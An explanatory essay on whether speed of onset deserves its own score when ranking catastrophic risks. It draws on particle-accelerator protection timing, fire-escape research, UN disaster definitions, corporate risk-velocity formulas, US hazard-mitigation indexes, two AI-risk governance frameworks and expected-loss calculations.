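# Speed of onset in ranking catastrophic risks

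## What speed of onset measures

Speed of onset is how quickly a threat, once under way, produces serious harm. It raises the question of whether two threats that are equally likely and would kill equally many people should rank equally if one kills in hours and the other over decades. They do under the usual method, because governments, companies and researchers mostly score a risk on its probability (the chance that it happens within a stated period) and its severity (the amount of harm if it does). In *Risk Assessment*, Montz, Tobin and Hagelman (2017) quote a 1976 definition of risk as "a measure of the probability and severity of harm".

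Speed of onset matters most for the most severe risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could gravely harm a very large number of people, often across the whole world. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. A town that floods every few years learns from each flood how long it has to react, but nobody can learn this way from a threat that can happen only once.

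A single score can also hide large differences between hazards. Montz and colleagues multiply an earthquake's magnitude by its yearly probability and get the same score, 0.075, for a magnitude 7.5 earthquake that comes once a century and a magnitude 1.5 tremor that comes once in twenty years, which most people would not feel. They object that the formula leaves out the people exposed and the expected losses. Time may be another such omission, or a properly measured severity may already account for it, but nobody can settle that while "speed" has several meanings.

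### Five different times

Someone who calls a threat fast may be referring to any of five quantities. The first is how far off the threat is, measured from today until it begins. The second is the time to harm, which runs from the start of the harmful sequence to the first serious harm. Strictly, "fast onset" means a short time to harm. The third is the time to the point of no return, which runs from the same start to the moment after which no available action would prevent or undo most of the harm. The fourth is the usable window, which runs from the first sign that people could act on to the point of no return. That sign may come well before the harmful sequence starts or long after. The fifth is how long the harm lasts.

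Four familiar threats show how far these can come apart. The entries are rough orders of magnitude for a plausible case of each.

| Threat | How far off | Time to harm | Point of no return | Usable window | How long the harm lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Possibly known decades ahead | Seconds from reaching the atmosphere | Perhaps years before impact | Possibly decades | Years, through the effect on climate |
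| Earthquake | Unknown | Seconds | Seconds after the rupture | Seconds, at best about a minute | Minutes of shaking, years of rebuilding |
| Drought | Uncertain, often a season or more | Months | Months to years after the rains fail | Months, if someone recognises it | Months to years |
| Infection with a long silent phase | Unknown | Years | Possibly before the first illness | Possibly none | Decades |

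An asteroid does its harm about as fast as any threat can, but it is among the slowest threats when measured by warning time. Its point of no return, the last chance to deflect it, also comes long before the impact. A spacecraft can change a large asteroid's course only slightly, and that change needs years to grow into a miss.

An earthquake, like an asteroid impact, strikes within seconds, but the two have little else in common. Seismologists can estimate the chance that a fault will rupture in the coming decades, but they cannot predict the day. The first usable warning is usually the rupture itself. Where an early-warning network exists, people some distance away get a few seconds or tens of seconds before the strong shaking arrives, which is enough time to brake a train but not to strengthen a bridge.

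Drought develops slowly, sometimes over years, and its onset is hard to pin down, according to the hazard glossary of the CIMA Foundation, an Italian research body. The window for responding should be long, but the first weeks of a drought look like any other dry weeks, so deciding when the window opens is partly a matter of judgement. A silent infection is harder still, because it may count as slow when measured by time to harm and yet pass the point of no return before anyone notices it.

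Risk managers face the same confusion over the term "risk velocity". Parkin (2022), in *Risk and control velocity*, found no agreed definition and divided it into four intervals: time to cause (from spotting a danger until it is close enough to threaten), time to impact (until the central accident), time to outcome (from the accident to each consequence) and time to recover. In one of Parkin's examples, a manufacturer replaced its three-pedal forklifts with a two-pedal model. About a year later, a driver braking in an emergency reacted as if on the old truck, pressed the wrong pedal and hit a colleague's forklift. The year before the crash, the moment of the crash and the month of repairs all count as velocities of that one event. The division is useful, but it does not include a point of no return. Parkin's companion measure, "control velocity", concerns how long a safeguard stays in working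 order, not how long it takes to work.

*Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012), a guide for companies, defines speed of onset as the time between an event and the moment the company first feels its effects. But the top grade of its 1-to-5 scale also includes "little or no warning". An asteroid discovered decades before impact would fit the grade's description of speed but not its description of warning.

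### Response time and the response ratio

To judge whether a threat that takes three days is fast, one must also know how long it takes to respond. Engineers who protect particle accelerators have had to make this comparison precisely. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, is a 26.7-kilometre ring in which proton beams make about 11,000 laps a second. At the design energy, each beam stores 362 megajoules. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), a study of how the collider and its experiments stay safe, reports that an uncontrolled loss of one megajoule, about 0.3 per cent of that energy, is enough to cause severe damage.

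Sakharov treats time as a protection variable in its own right. A safeguard can be highly reliable, and independent of every other safeguard, and still be worthless because it acts too late. The response time is a sum of five parts:

response time = time to detect + time to decide + time to communicate + time to act + time to take effect

At the collider all five are short, and engineers have measured them. Sensors around the ring detect the shower of particles from a straying beam, and their electronics compare the signal with a threshold. Detection and decision together take about 80 microseconds (millionths of a second). *Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* (2020) gives the times for the remaining steps. The request to remove the beam can take up to 100 microseconds to reach the dumping system. That system then waits up to 89 microseconds for a gap in the stream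 of protons, so that its magnets can switch on without spraying particles around the tunnel, and takes another 89 to steer the whole beam out of the ring. These steps add up to as much as 278 microseconds after detection, or roughly three laps of the ring.

The same sum applies to a government facing a flood or an outbreak, but over days or months instead of microseconds. The decision may well take the longest, whereas the collider's designers made theirs years in advance and built it into the system. The last term includes the time people take to leave after an evacuation order, since the order doesn't protect them until they have left.

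The response ratio, which Sakharov calls the protection timing ratio, is the response time divided by the usable window. A response can arrive in time if the ratio is below 1, but comes too late if it is above 1, however well the response works.

Two kinds of failure at the collider show the difference. In one, damaging losses take about a millisecond to develop. Detection takes 80 microseconds and removing the beam takes about 280, so the ratio is 360 ÷ 1,000, or 0.36, and the automatic system can remove the beam in time. In the other, a kicker magnet, which deflects the beam with a sharp pulse, misfires, and the beam can strike vulnerable equipment within three laps. That leaves at most 270 microseconds, so the ratio is at least 360 ÷ 270, or 1.33, and a response that begins with detection comes too late to prevent the first strike. The collider relies instead on absorbers and collimators,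 which are blocks of robust material placed where the stray beam would go. They are a standing defence, meaning protection that is in place before the threat begins and needs no decision at the time.

Even with instant detection, the beam could not be removed in time after a kicker misfire, because removal takes 280 microseconds and only 270 are available, a ratio of 1.04. A misfire also gives no earlier sign, since the beam moves at once. When a power supply fails, however, the current in the magnet starts to change several laps before particles begin to stray, so monitoring the current gives more time to respond. For this reason Sakharov, which first counted the available time from the start of the failure, counts it for fast failures from the earliest detectable precursor. The available time therefore depends partly on what the defender has chosen to monitor.

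Designers can also lengthen the window by delaying the damage. *Fast Failures in the LHC and the future High Luminosity LHC* specifies that a fast failure must not cause critical losses within ten laps, or about 890 microseconds. With the quicker sensors, this requirement keeps the ratio near 0.4, though some detection systems need several laps to evaluate a signal and use more of that time.

Sakharov warns that a ratio close to 1 leaves little protection against errors in the model, worn equipment or a failure that unfolds slightly differently from the one in the plans. It therefore makes sense to call a threat slow only when its ratio is well below 1, and fast when its ratio is above 1. A response might or might not catch threats in between, such as one with a ratio of 0.95.

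### Why "fast" depends on the defender

On this usage, the same threat can be fast for one person and slow for another. In 1980 the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) defined the available escape time in a house fire as the interval between the alarm and the arrival of hazardous conditions. Fire engineers compare it with the time people need to get out. In a hypothetical sofa fire, conditions become hazardous three minutes after the alarm. A resident who needs ninety seconds to wake up and walk out has a ratio of time needed to time available of 0.5, while a neighbour on a walking frame who needs five minutes has a ratio of 1.67.

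*Improving Smoke Alarm Performance* (Cleary 2014) reports that in two sets of NIST experiments, properly installed alarms of either common type gave most people enough time to escape in many fires, but elderly, disabled or cognitively impaired occupants could run out of time. Ionisation alarms were much slower to react to long smouldering fires, and photoelectric alarms were somewhat slower to react to quick flaming ones, so detection time depends on both the alarm and the fire. American statistics for 2007 to 2011 show that in fatal home fires where the alarm had sounded, a third of the victims were trying to escape or to rescue someone when they were fatally injured. Some of them presumably faced obstacles other than a lack of time, but a working alarm did not guarantee enough time to escape.

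Cleary's calculations also treat the delay before people start to move as a range of values that differs between groups, and they give a probability of escape. This is a better way to express the response ratio, because for most large threats neither the response time nor the window is a single known number. With a ratio of "about 0.8", there may still be a substantial chance of being too late.

The ratio also depends on which harm one is trying to prevent. A beam loss at the collider can quench a magnet (knock it out of its superconducting state) well before it can damage the metal, so a response may come too late to prevent the quench but early enough to save the magnet. Similarly, a response to a larger threat may come too late to prevent the first deaths but early enough to prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who calls a threat "too fast to stop" therefore has to specify which harm they mean.

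### Sudden-onset and slow-onset disasters

Disaster agencies use an older distinction that does not take the defender into account. The standard wording is in the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's glossary, *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, which draws on an expert report that the General Assembly adopted in February 2017. A sudden-onset disaster results from an event that "emerges quickly or unexpectedly", such as an earthquake, volcanic eruption, flash flood, chemical explosion or transport accident. A slow-onset disaster "emerges gradually over time", as with drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease.

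No number of hours or days separates sudden-onset from slow-onset disasters. The phrase "quickly or unexpectedly" also combines speed with surprise, which need not occur together. A volcano may rumble for weeks before it erupts, so the eruption is quick but expected. The speed of onset also depends on when one starts measuring, because UNDRR defines a disaster as the result of hazardous events meeting exposure and vulnerability. An earthquake's shaking is sudden, but the badly built housing it brings down may have accumulated over decades.

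Other UN bodies define slow onset differently. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, calls an emergency slow-onset if it develops gradually and does not emerge from "a single, distinct event", and gives drought as a common example. *Slow Onset Events*, a page from the UN climate body UNFCCC, lists eight processes, including desertification, glacial retreat and rising seas, but not drought. Epidemics are the hardest to classify. UNDRR classifies them as slow-onset, while WHO's *Key Definitions* allows public health emergencies to be either sudden or slow, and the CIMA Foundation's glossary describes disease as an "often sudden" increase in cases. These classifications may not conflict, since "onset" can mean the first infection or the week in which hospitals fill.

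Labels such as slow-onset and sudden-onset don't show whether there is time to act. A drought is slow-onset, but if a government needs nine months to bring in food and has only six from the first sign it will believe, the ratio of time needed to time available is 1.5. A flash flood is sudden-onset, but some people still have time to escape. The 1976 flash flood in Big Thompson Canyon, Colorado, killed over 140 people, and Montz and colleagues recount that many of them had tried to outrun it in their cars. Climbing the canyon side was the better choice because it took people out of the water's path.

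## The case for giving speed its own score

A planner may know that a hazard has a one-in-ten chance of striking this year and would probably kill fifty people, but not know whether there will be an hour or a month to react. The case for rating speed separately starts from this gap. Curtis and Carey write in their guide for companies that "Likelihood and impact alone do not paint the whole picture." A company also has to ask how fast a risk could arise, how fast it could respond or recover, and how much downtime it could tolerate. They add that unlikely events often happen with astonishing speed, so a company that prepares mainly for likely events may have the least practice in responding to the fastest ones.

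Speed of onset can change what a planner should do even if the threatened loss stays the same size. Baloglu and Cakali (2022), in *Missing Aspects of the Risk*, imagine a summer-season hotel whose foreign guests may cancel because of unrest in their country. If the unrest begins in January, the hotel has about four months to write cancellation fees into its contracts or buy insurance. If it begins in May, the hotel can do little more than advertise for last-minute bookings and discount longer stays.

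A column for speed also makes people consider how fast a risk would arrive. *Effective project risk management using the concept of risk velocity* (Osundahunsi, 2012) cites a 2007 Deloitte survey in which 70 per cent of finance executives agreed that velocity was a core consideration, but only 11 per cent had included it in their risk assessments. Most of those who thought speed mattered had left it out, and a column for it would have made that harder. The survey doesn't show that the 11 per cent made better decisions. By 2015 the practice was more familiar, at least among companies interested in risk management. *Survey of Risk Assessment Practices* (Hancock, 2015) found that velocity and preparedness were the most common ratings after likelihood and impact, but the companies in its sample all sat on the advisory board of a university risk-management programme.

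### Speed as a second look

Curtis and Carey, both then at Deloitte, wrote their guide for COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations. Their scale for speed of onset scores a risk 1 if its effects take a year or more to arrive, 2 for several months, 3 for a few months, 4 for days to a few weeks, and 5 if they arrive at once. The scale separates a factory explosion from the slow retirement of experienced staff, though assessors may well disagree about where "a few" months become "several".

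Companies usually first rank their risks by a score that leaves out the speed rating, such as impact multiplied by likelihood. They then review the list against other factors, including speed, impact alone, and the gap between the current level of risk and the level they are willing to accept.

In the guide's example, a company rates 60 risks and plots them on a heat map, a chart of likelihood against impact with a red zone for the gravest. The size of each dot shows the speed of the risk. Twelve risks land in the red zone, including a breach of the US law against bribing foreign officials (impact 4.0, likelihood 4.0) and consolidation among the company's suppliers (impact 3.8, likelihood 4.2). Multiplying impact by likelihood gives 16.0 and 15.96, which are practically equal, but the bribery breach has a speed rating of 5 and the consolidation a rating of 1. The company needs a plan for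 a bribery case before one arises, whereas it can adapt to supplier mergers as they happen.

The managers then plot the twelve risks again, replacing likelihood with vulnerability, which measures how poorly prepared the company is. A supply-chain disruption and a jump in the price of copper both have a speed of 4, but the company has hedged against copper prices, so its vulnerability there is 2.3, compared with 3.8 for the supply chain. Curtis and Carey conclude that the supply chain needs action. A fast risk may need little more work if a defence is already in place, and managers can see this only if speed and preparedness appear side by side.

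Curtis and Carey warn that the ratings are labels and unsuitable for arithmetic, although they accept that some companies multiply impact by likelihood to get a preliminary ranking. On their own speed scale, moving from 1 to 2 might mean that the harm arrives in six months instead of twelve, while moving from 4 to 5 might mean that it arrives in one second instead of two weeks, which is more than a million times faster. Each move counts as one point, so any sum or product of these ratings depends partly on how someone chose to number the levels.

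COSO's revised framework of 2017 avoids the problem by using speed to break ties. As Baloglu and Cakali describe it, a company that finds two risks equally severe should prioritize the faster one.

### Formulas that build speed into the total

Many practitioners do the arithmetic anyway. Wolters Kluwer's *What is risk velocity and should you track it?* (2021) gives a formula from Karel Simpson, a corporate risk manager:

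risk score = (impact × likelihood) + velocity

Velocity is 3 for a risk that strikes within hours to days, 2 for days to weeks and 1 for weeks to months. A risk with an impact of 4 and a likelihood of 4 would ordinarily score 16. Adding velocity raises the score to 19, 18 or 17. Comsure's *A 3D Perspective on Modern Risk Prioritisation* (2025) presents the same calculation.

The weakness of adding points for speed is that the bonus is the same however serious the risk. A trivial risk, rated 1 for both impact and likelihood, goes from 1 to 4 if it strikes within days, while the worst possible risk goes from 25 to 28. If speed matters because it takes away the chance to prevent harm, it should matter more when there is more harm to prevent.

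Wolters Kluwer also gives a formula from Harry Hall, a project-risk consultant, who adds velocity to likelihood and multiplies the result by impact. The bonus for speed now grows with impact, but a point of speed counts the same as a point of likelihood. On five-point scales, an almost impossible catastrophe that strikes at once (likelihood 1, velocity 5, impact 5) scores (1 + 5) × 5 = 30, the same as a nearly certain one that takes more than a year (likelihood 5, velocity 1, impact 5).

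The choice of formula can change the ranking. Among Curtis and Carey's twelve gravest risks, the bribery case ranks sixth by impact times likelihood, fourth with the speed rating added at the end, and third with Hall's formula.

Osundahunsi uses division instead of addition, defining the urgency of a response as the ordinary risk score divided by the number of days until impact. A risk with a score of 72 that is 30 days away has an urgency of 2.4, as does one with a score of 36 that is 15 days away. Days are at least real quantities, and the result is a sensible guide to what a team should work on this week, but it is a poor guide to importance. A risk with a score of 1.2 that will strike in twelve hours also has an urgency of 2.4, and urgency grows without limit as the time approaches zero. The formula also counts days from today, so it measures how far off a threat is rather than its speed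 of onset.

Baloglu and Cakali prefer to multiply impact, likelihood, duration and speed, and suggest scoring the last two from 0 to 2. Taken literally, this formula gives a threat rated 0 for speed a total score of 0, however likely and deadly it is. They concede that speed helps to determine impact, so one could object that scoring it separately counts it twice.

These formulas may do less damage in companies than they could, because managers don't treat the result as final. Every company in Hancock's survey took its scores to a meeting, typically of senior managers, who challenged the ranking and could change it. One consumer-goods company included velocity in its score, adding it to the average of likelihood and impact and subtracting a rating for how well the company managed the risk. An industrial-goods company rated velocity on a five-point scale but left it out of the score, which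 is closer to what Curtis and Carey recommend.

### The Priority Risk Index

American local governments have gone further than most companies in turning speed into a fixed share of a total. Counties and tribes write hazard mitigation plans, which set out what they will do to reduce the damage from future disasters, and many rank their hazards with a formula called the Priority Risk Index. *Modification of the Priority Risk Index* (2021) describes its use as increasing. Wake County (2020), in North Carolina, gives it as:

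index = 0.30 × probability + 0.30 × impact + 0.20 × spatial extent + 0.10 × warning time + 0.10 × duration

Planners rate each item from 1 to 4. For warning time, a hazard gets a 1 if people usually have more than 24 hours, a 2 for 12 to 24 hours, a 3 for 6 to 12 hours and a 4 for less than 6 hours. Going from the longest warning to the shortest adds 0.3 to the index. Wake County sorts hazards into high, moderate and low risk, so that increase can move a hazard near a boundary into a higher category. This matters most at the boundary between low and moderate, because the county develops no mitigation actions for low-risk hazards.

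The Sauk-Suiattle Indian Tribe, in Washington State, uses a version with different weights. The totals in its *2025 Hazards of Concern Ranking Scores* (2025) exactly fit weights of 40 per cent for probability, 20 for magnitude, 20 for extent, 15 for warning time and 5 for duration. The last column below gives the totals with warning time removed and the remainder divided by 0.85, so that the other four weights again add up to 100 per cent.

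| Hazard | Probability | Magnitude | Extent | Warning time | Duration | Tribe's score | Score without warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3.85 | 3.82 |
| Flood | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3.05 | 3.41 |
| Severe weather | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.90 | 3.24 |
| Wildfire | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.85 | 2.65 |
| Volcano | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| Drought | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.35 | 2.59 |
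| Landslide | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.35 | 2.06 |

Wildfire scores 1.20 for probability, 0.40 for magnitude, 0.60 for extent, 0.60 for warning time and 0.05 for duration, for a total of 2.85. A volcanic eruption scores 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.15 and 0.20 in the same categories, for a total of 2.75. Wildfire ranks higher only because it gives little or no warning. If warning time is removed and the remaining scores are rescaled, the eruption leads by 3.06 to 2.65. Landslide, which ties with drought on the tribe's score, then falls about half a point behind drought.

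Earthquake, flood and severe weather keep the top three places with or without a speed score, so speed changes the order only in the lower part of the list. Whether that improves the ranking depends on what the ranking is for. With a day's notice of an eruption, people can leave, but the ash will load their roofs just as heavily. In a single column for warning time, a day's notice gets the same score whether the main loss would be lives or buildings.

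### What would justify a weight

Planners need a reason to give warning time 15 per cent instead of 5 or 30. The Sauk-Suiattle Indian Tribe's *Hazard Mitigation Plan Update* (2020), a draft from five years earlier, gave it 10 per cent and magnitude 25. The planners explained the rating by writing, "Sudden-impact hazards with no advanced warning are of greater concern." That is a reason to give speed some weight, but it doesn't favour any particular number.

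The exact weight given to warning time affects the ranking. When the older weights are applied to the 2025 ratings, the volcano scores 2.90 and wildfire 2.75, and the tie between drought and landslide breaks in favour of drought, by 2.40 to 2.30. Moving five percentage points from magnitude to warning time reverses the order of wildfire and volcano. The two change places when warning time reaches 13 per cent, and a general concern about sudden hazards hardly seems enough to justify choosing 15 per cent over 12.

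One way to test the weight on speed is to compare it with the weight on probability. With the weights that fit the 2025 scores, going from more than a day's warning to none adds 0.45 (3 × 0.15) to a hazard's score, while one step up in probability adds 0.40. In the tribe's 2020 definitions, the step from "possible" to "likely" raises a hazard's yearly chance from between 1 and 10 per cent to between 10 and 100 per cent, roughly a tenfold increase. If those definitions still hold, the tribe treats losing a day's warning as slightly worse than a tenfold rise in frequency.

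That weight may be about right for some hazards. If a day's notice lets nine in ten of the people in danger escape, then ten times as many die without it, which is as bad as the same disaster happening ten times as often with a warning. For a hazard that mainly destroys crops or buildings, a day's notice might save very little, and the same weight would be far too high. A planner could justify a weight for each hazard with evidence of how much harm a warning prevents. But the planner could also put that evidence straight into the estimate of severity, and would then have less need for a separate column.

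The width of the bands causes another problem, especially for catastrophic risks. In the index as Wake County (2024) applies it, drought, hurricanes and infectious disease all get the lowest rating for warning time, because people usually have more than 24 hours. A hurricane may be days away and a drought may take months to develop, but both get the same rating. An epidemic also gets the lowest rating even if the county would need several weeks to organise a response. Because the scale stops at one day, it suits evacuations but not slower responses such as manufacturing a vaccine.

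Georgetown University's *Impact, Likelihood and Velocity* handles this better by rating velocity on two measures. Time to impact is high if the university would feel the effects in under three months, medium for three to nine months and low beyond that. Reaction time depends on whether the university would have time to react and plan before the serious consequences arrive. A threat two months away would rate high for time to impact, but it might rate low for reaction time if the university could deal with it in an afternoon. The reaction-time measure is a rough verbal version of the response ratio, and unlike a fixed number of hours, it makes sense for both an earthquake and an epidemic.

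There is also no obvious place to stop adding columns. *Modification of the Priority Risk Index* proposes a sixth category for vulnerability because the existing five leave it out. COSO's 2017 framework lists adaptability, complexity, persistence and recovery alongside velocity. All of these matter, but that can't be enough to justify adding them to the sum, because every new column reduces the weight of the others.

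A total also hides how fast a threat is, which planners need to know. If a threat is so fast that any reaction would come too late, they should spend their money on standing defences. If it leaves a few days, they may do better to train a response team and buy better sensors. Either threat could have a total score of 2.85. The argument for showing speed next to the ranking is therefore much stronger than the argument for adding it to the total. Some governments list fast and slow threats separately, as the UK does with acute and chronic risks.

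### Two uses for AI

Two recent frameworks for AI risk explicitly include speed without calculating a total score. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for AI companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its section on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers systemic risk. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of those models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

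Beyond these essential characteristics, the chapter lists six contributing ones. One is "high velocity", which means that a risk "can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations". The other five are that the risk grows with a model's capabilities, that it grows with the model's reach, that it can set off further risks, that its effects are hard or impossible to reverse, and that a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

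The wording compares the threat with the defence, as the response ratio does, without setting a number of hours. It also separates speed from reversibility. A cyberattack may spread within minutes, but victims may still be able to restore their files from backups, while a slow change may be permanent by the time anyone objects.

Companies use the list to identify which risks they must assess. The drafters took the same characteristics into account when naming four risks that every signatory has to consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Nobody assigns points for velocity, and a risk can qualify without it. Where the list's meaning is in doubt, signatories are to read it in light of the probability and severity of harm, the two factors in the AI Act's definition of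 risk. Speed therefore helps identify risks but isn't a third factor in the definition. This avoids having to choose a weight for speed, but leaves open how much attention a fast risk should get compared with a slow one.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, gives speed a larger role. The programme behind it, led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, plots AI risks on a four-cell grid of urgency against potential consequences, with different responses for different cells. Urgency depends on how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how long there is to intervene. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm would reach, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed.

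| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly localised | Rapid response | Report incidents, coordinate between platforms, warn people and help them get redress |
| Lower | Widespread, building up gradually | Long-term monitoring | Track effects on work and education, and adjust training and teaching early |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | Test for dangerous capabilities, restrict or postpone release, keep the means to take over or roll back |
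| Lower | Localised and easy to correct | Routine management | Quality checks, human review, user feedback and periodic reassessment |

The grid separates risks by the kind of treatment they need, whereas a points system would only put the fast and severe ones at the top of a list. For those risks, most of the work has to happen before anyone deploys the AI system. Rapid response is the priority for harms such as a wave of AI-assisted fraud, where each incident is limited and catching one quickly can prevent the next. Slow but widespread harms have their own category, so a low urgency rating doesn't push them to the bottom.

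Urgency on this grid also includes harm that is already occurring, however, so it does not measure speed alone. Deepfake fraud is urgent partly because it happens every day. An AI takeover has never happened, so it would count as less urgent on that part of the test, even if it would leave almost no time to intervene. The programme sets no thresholds and gives no rule for combining the three parts. It does call for particular emphasis on safeguards before deployment for advances that could lead to artificial superintelligence, which puts them with the urgent and severe risks despite the lack of past cases. That placement seems right, but it rests on judgement, and an assessor who gave more weight to recorded incidents could assign the same threat to long-term monitoring.

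The grid also has no axis for probability. The frequency of existing harm partly stands in for it, but not for threats without a track record. Two unprecedented catastrophes with the same speed and consequences would share a cell even if one were a hundred times more likely. The grid can therefore help a government choose the type of response, but to decide how much to spend on each threat, the government would still need to estimate how likely it is.

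The programme expects risks to move between cells and recommends regular review. Connecting an AI system more deeply to critical infrastructure may shorten the time available to intervene, and better safeguards may make a risk manageable by routine means again. A speed rating from two years ago may therefore be wrong today even if the threat itself has not changed.

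## The case that probability and severity already include speed

Speed may not need its own score, because a careful estimate of severity already depends on it. Decision analysts compare risks by expected loss, which they calculate by multiplying each possible outcome's probability by its severity and adding the results. On this view, a fast threat is worse than a slow one only because people have less chance to limit the harm. Once an analyst has estimated how much harm would remain after people react, a separate speed score adds no information. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, observes that many methods omit a separate factor for control (detection, mitigation and reaction) on the grounds that a lower probability or impact can represent it.

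### How speed enters the expected loss

Let p be the probability that a threat begins, and let S be its severity before response, meaning the expected harm if nobody responds. Let e be the share of that harm that a timely response would prevent, and let q be the probability that the response comes in time, which is the probability that the response ratio is below 1.

Once the threat is under way, the response either arrives in time, leaving a harm of S × (1 − e), or comes too late, leaving the full harm S. Weighting these two outcomes by their probabilities gives the severity after response:

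severity after response = q × S × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × S = S × (1 − e × q)

Multiplying by the probability of the threat gives the expected loss:

expected loss = p × S × (1 − e × q)

Two hypothetical threats differ only in speed. Each has a 10 per cent chance of occurring and would kill 100 million people if nobody responded. A timely response would prevent 80 per cent of the deaths.

| | Slow threat | Fast threat |
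|---|---|---|
| Probability (p) | 10% | 10% |
| Severity before response (S) | 100 million deaths | 100 million deaths |
| Share of harm a timely response prevents (e) | 80% | 80% |
| Chance the response comes in time (q) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Severity after response | 28 million deaths | 92 million deaths |
| Expected loss | 2.8 million deaths | 9.2 million deaths |

The fast threat is about 3.3 times as bad, entirely because of the difference in q. A score based on p and S alone would rank the two equally.

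Speed matters more when a timely response can prevent more of the deaths. The gap between the two threats is 6.4 million expected deaths, which is p × S × e multiplied by the difference in q. If a timely response could prevent only 10 per cent of the deaths, the expected losses would be 9.1 and 9.9 million, and speed would hardly matter. With e at 80 per cent, speed can multiply expected deaths by at most five, which happens when one threat never allows a timely response and the other always does.

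The formula assumes that a late response prevents no harm, but a late response often saves some people. An analyst can allow for this by replacing e × q with the share of harm prevented, averaged over the times when the response might take effect. Some responses also stop a threat before it does any harm, and the analyst could then lower p instead of the severity. Either method works, but lowering both for the same response would count its benefit twice.

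### Counting speed twice

Whether adding a speed score is a mistake depends on which measure of severity the planner starts from. Companies make a similar distinction between inherent and residual risk. Curtis and Carey cite COSO's definitions, in which inherent risk is the risk if management does nothing to change its likelihood or impact, and residual risk is what remains after management responds.

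They report that, in practice, companies use "inherent risk" and "residual risk" in two conflicting ways. Some use "inherent" for the level of risk if the present safeguards fail, and "residual" for the level if those safeguards work as designed. Others use "inherent" for the present level with the safeguards working, and "residual" for the level after the company adds new ones. An inherent severity score of 4 may therefore leave out the effect of the response at one company and include it at another.

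Even a residual rating can leave out speed. Suppose an assessor assumes that the response to each of the two example threats works as designed, which includes arriving in time. The residual severity is then 20 million deaths for both threats, just as the inherent severity is 100 million for both. The residual ratings differ, at 28 million and 92 million, only if the assessor also allows for the chance that the response arrives too late.

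Suppose a planner calculates each threat's expected loss from severity after response, then raises the figure for every fast threat by half. The fast threat's figure rises from 9.2 million to 13.8 million deaths, almost five times the slow threat's 2.8 million. The planner has counted speed twice, because the low value of q had already made the fast threat 3.3 times as bad. As a result, the planner would rank the fast threat above a third, slow threat with an expected loss of 11 million deaths, even though the third threat is worse.

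If the planner starts from severity before response, both threats begin at 10 million expected deaths, and the speed score raises the fast one to 15 million. This ranks them correctly, but the 50 per cent increase only crudely approximates the effect of q. The correct multiplier is 3.3 when a timely response prevents 80 per cent of the harm, and about 1.3 when it prevents 30 per cent. A single speed score can't fit both cases, though using one here is still better than treating the threats as equal.

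Krisper also argues that if two scales always show the same value, the second adds no information. Curtis and Carey acknowledge a similar overlap in their own ratings. They write that a company more vulnerable to an event will suffer a higher impact, and that missing controls make the event more likely. Their vulnerability rating is useful for choosing what to fix, but multiplying it by an impact rating that already reflects the company's weak preparation would exaggerate the risk.

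Engineers face the same problem in failure mode and effects analysis, which multiplies ratings for a fault's severity, how easily it can be detected, and other factors. Krisper objects that better detection can greatly reduce the score without reducing the hazard itself. Detection lowers the expected loss in the formula above only by raising q, and only if people can do something useful in the time gained. For example, an alarm that sounds one second before an explosion may score well for detection without saving anyone.

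### FEMA's National Risk Index

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has built a national risk ranking on expected loss, with no term for speed. Its National Risk Index compares counties, and smaller areas called census tracts, on 18 natural hazards. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, lists its three components as expected annual loss, social vulnerability and community resilience. FEMA's *National Risk Index Technical Documentation* (2023) gives the central calculation:

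expected annual loss = exposure × annualized frequency × historic loss ratio

Exposure is the value of the buildings, people, crops and livestock in the hazard's path. To put everything in dollars, FEMA counts each death, or every ten injuries, as a loss of $11.6 million. Annualized frequency is the expected number of events per year, and the historic loss ratio is the average share of the exposed value that one event destroys.

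In FEMA's example, a county has $28.21 billion of buildings exposed to hail and 3.9 hail events a year. An average event destroys about 0.003 per cent of the buildings' value, so the expected building loss is $3.47 million a year. Deaths and injuries among the 310,235 residents add $185,600, equivalent to 0.016 of a death, and damage to agriculture adds $968. FEMA then multiplies the total, about $3.66 million, by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is higher where residents are more vulnerable and the community is less resilient. Each community has one such factor for all hazards, so it is the same for a tornado as for a drought.

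Speed still affects the result through the historic loss ratio. FEMA calculates this ratio for most hazards from losses recorded between 1996 and 2019, which depended partly on whether people had time to react. More residents may die in a tornado that gives them ten minutes' warning than in a hurricane that gives them two days to leave. The ratio therefore measures severity after people have responded, so a county that based its impact rating on it and then added points for short warning would count speed twice.

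This works well only for hazards with a long record. FEMA concedes that its use of annual frequencies makes losses from rare, high-consequence events hard to estimate. It says that modeling long-run probabilities helps with earthquakes, hurricanes, tsunamis and volcanic activity, but in 2023 only the earthquake data were good enough for an accurate estimate. FEMA improved its methods for tsunamis and volcanoes in a December 2025 update. A historical ratio also reflects the warnings and evacuations of its own period, so it will overstate future losses if forecasting improves and understate them if warning services decline.

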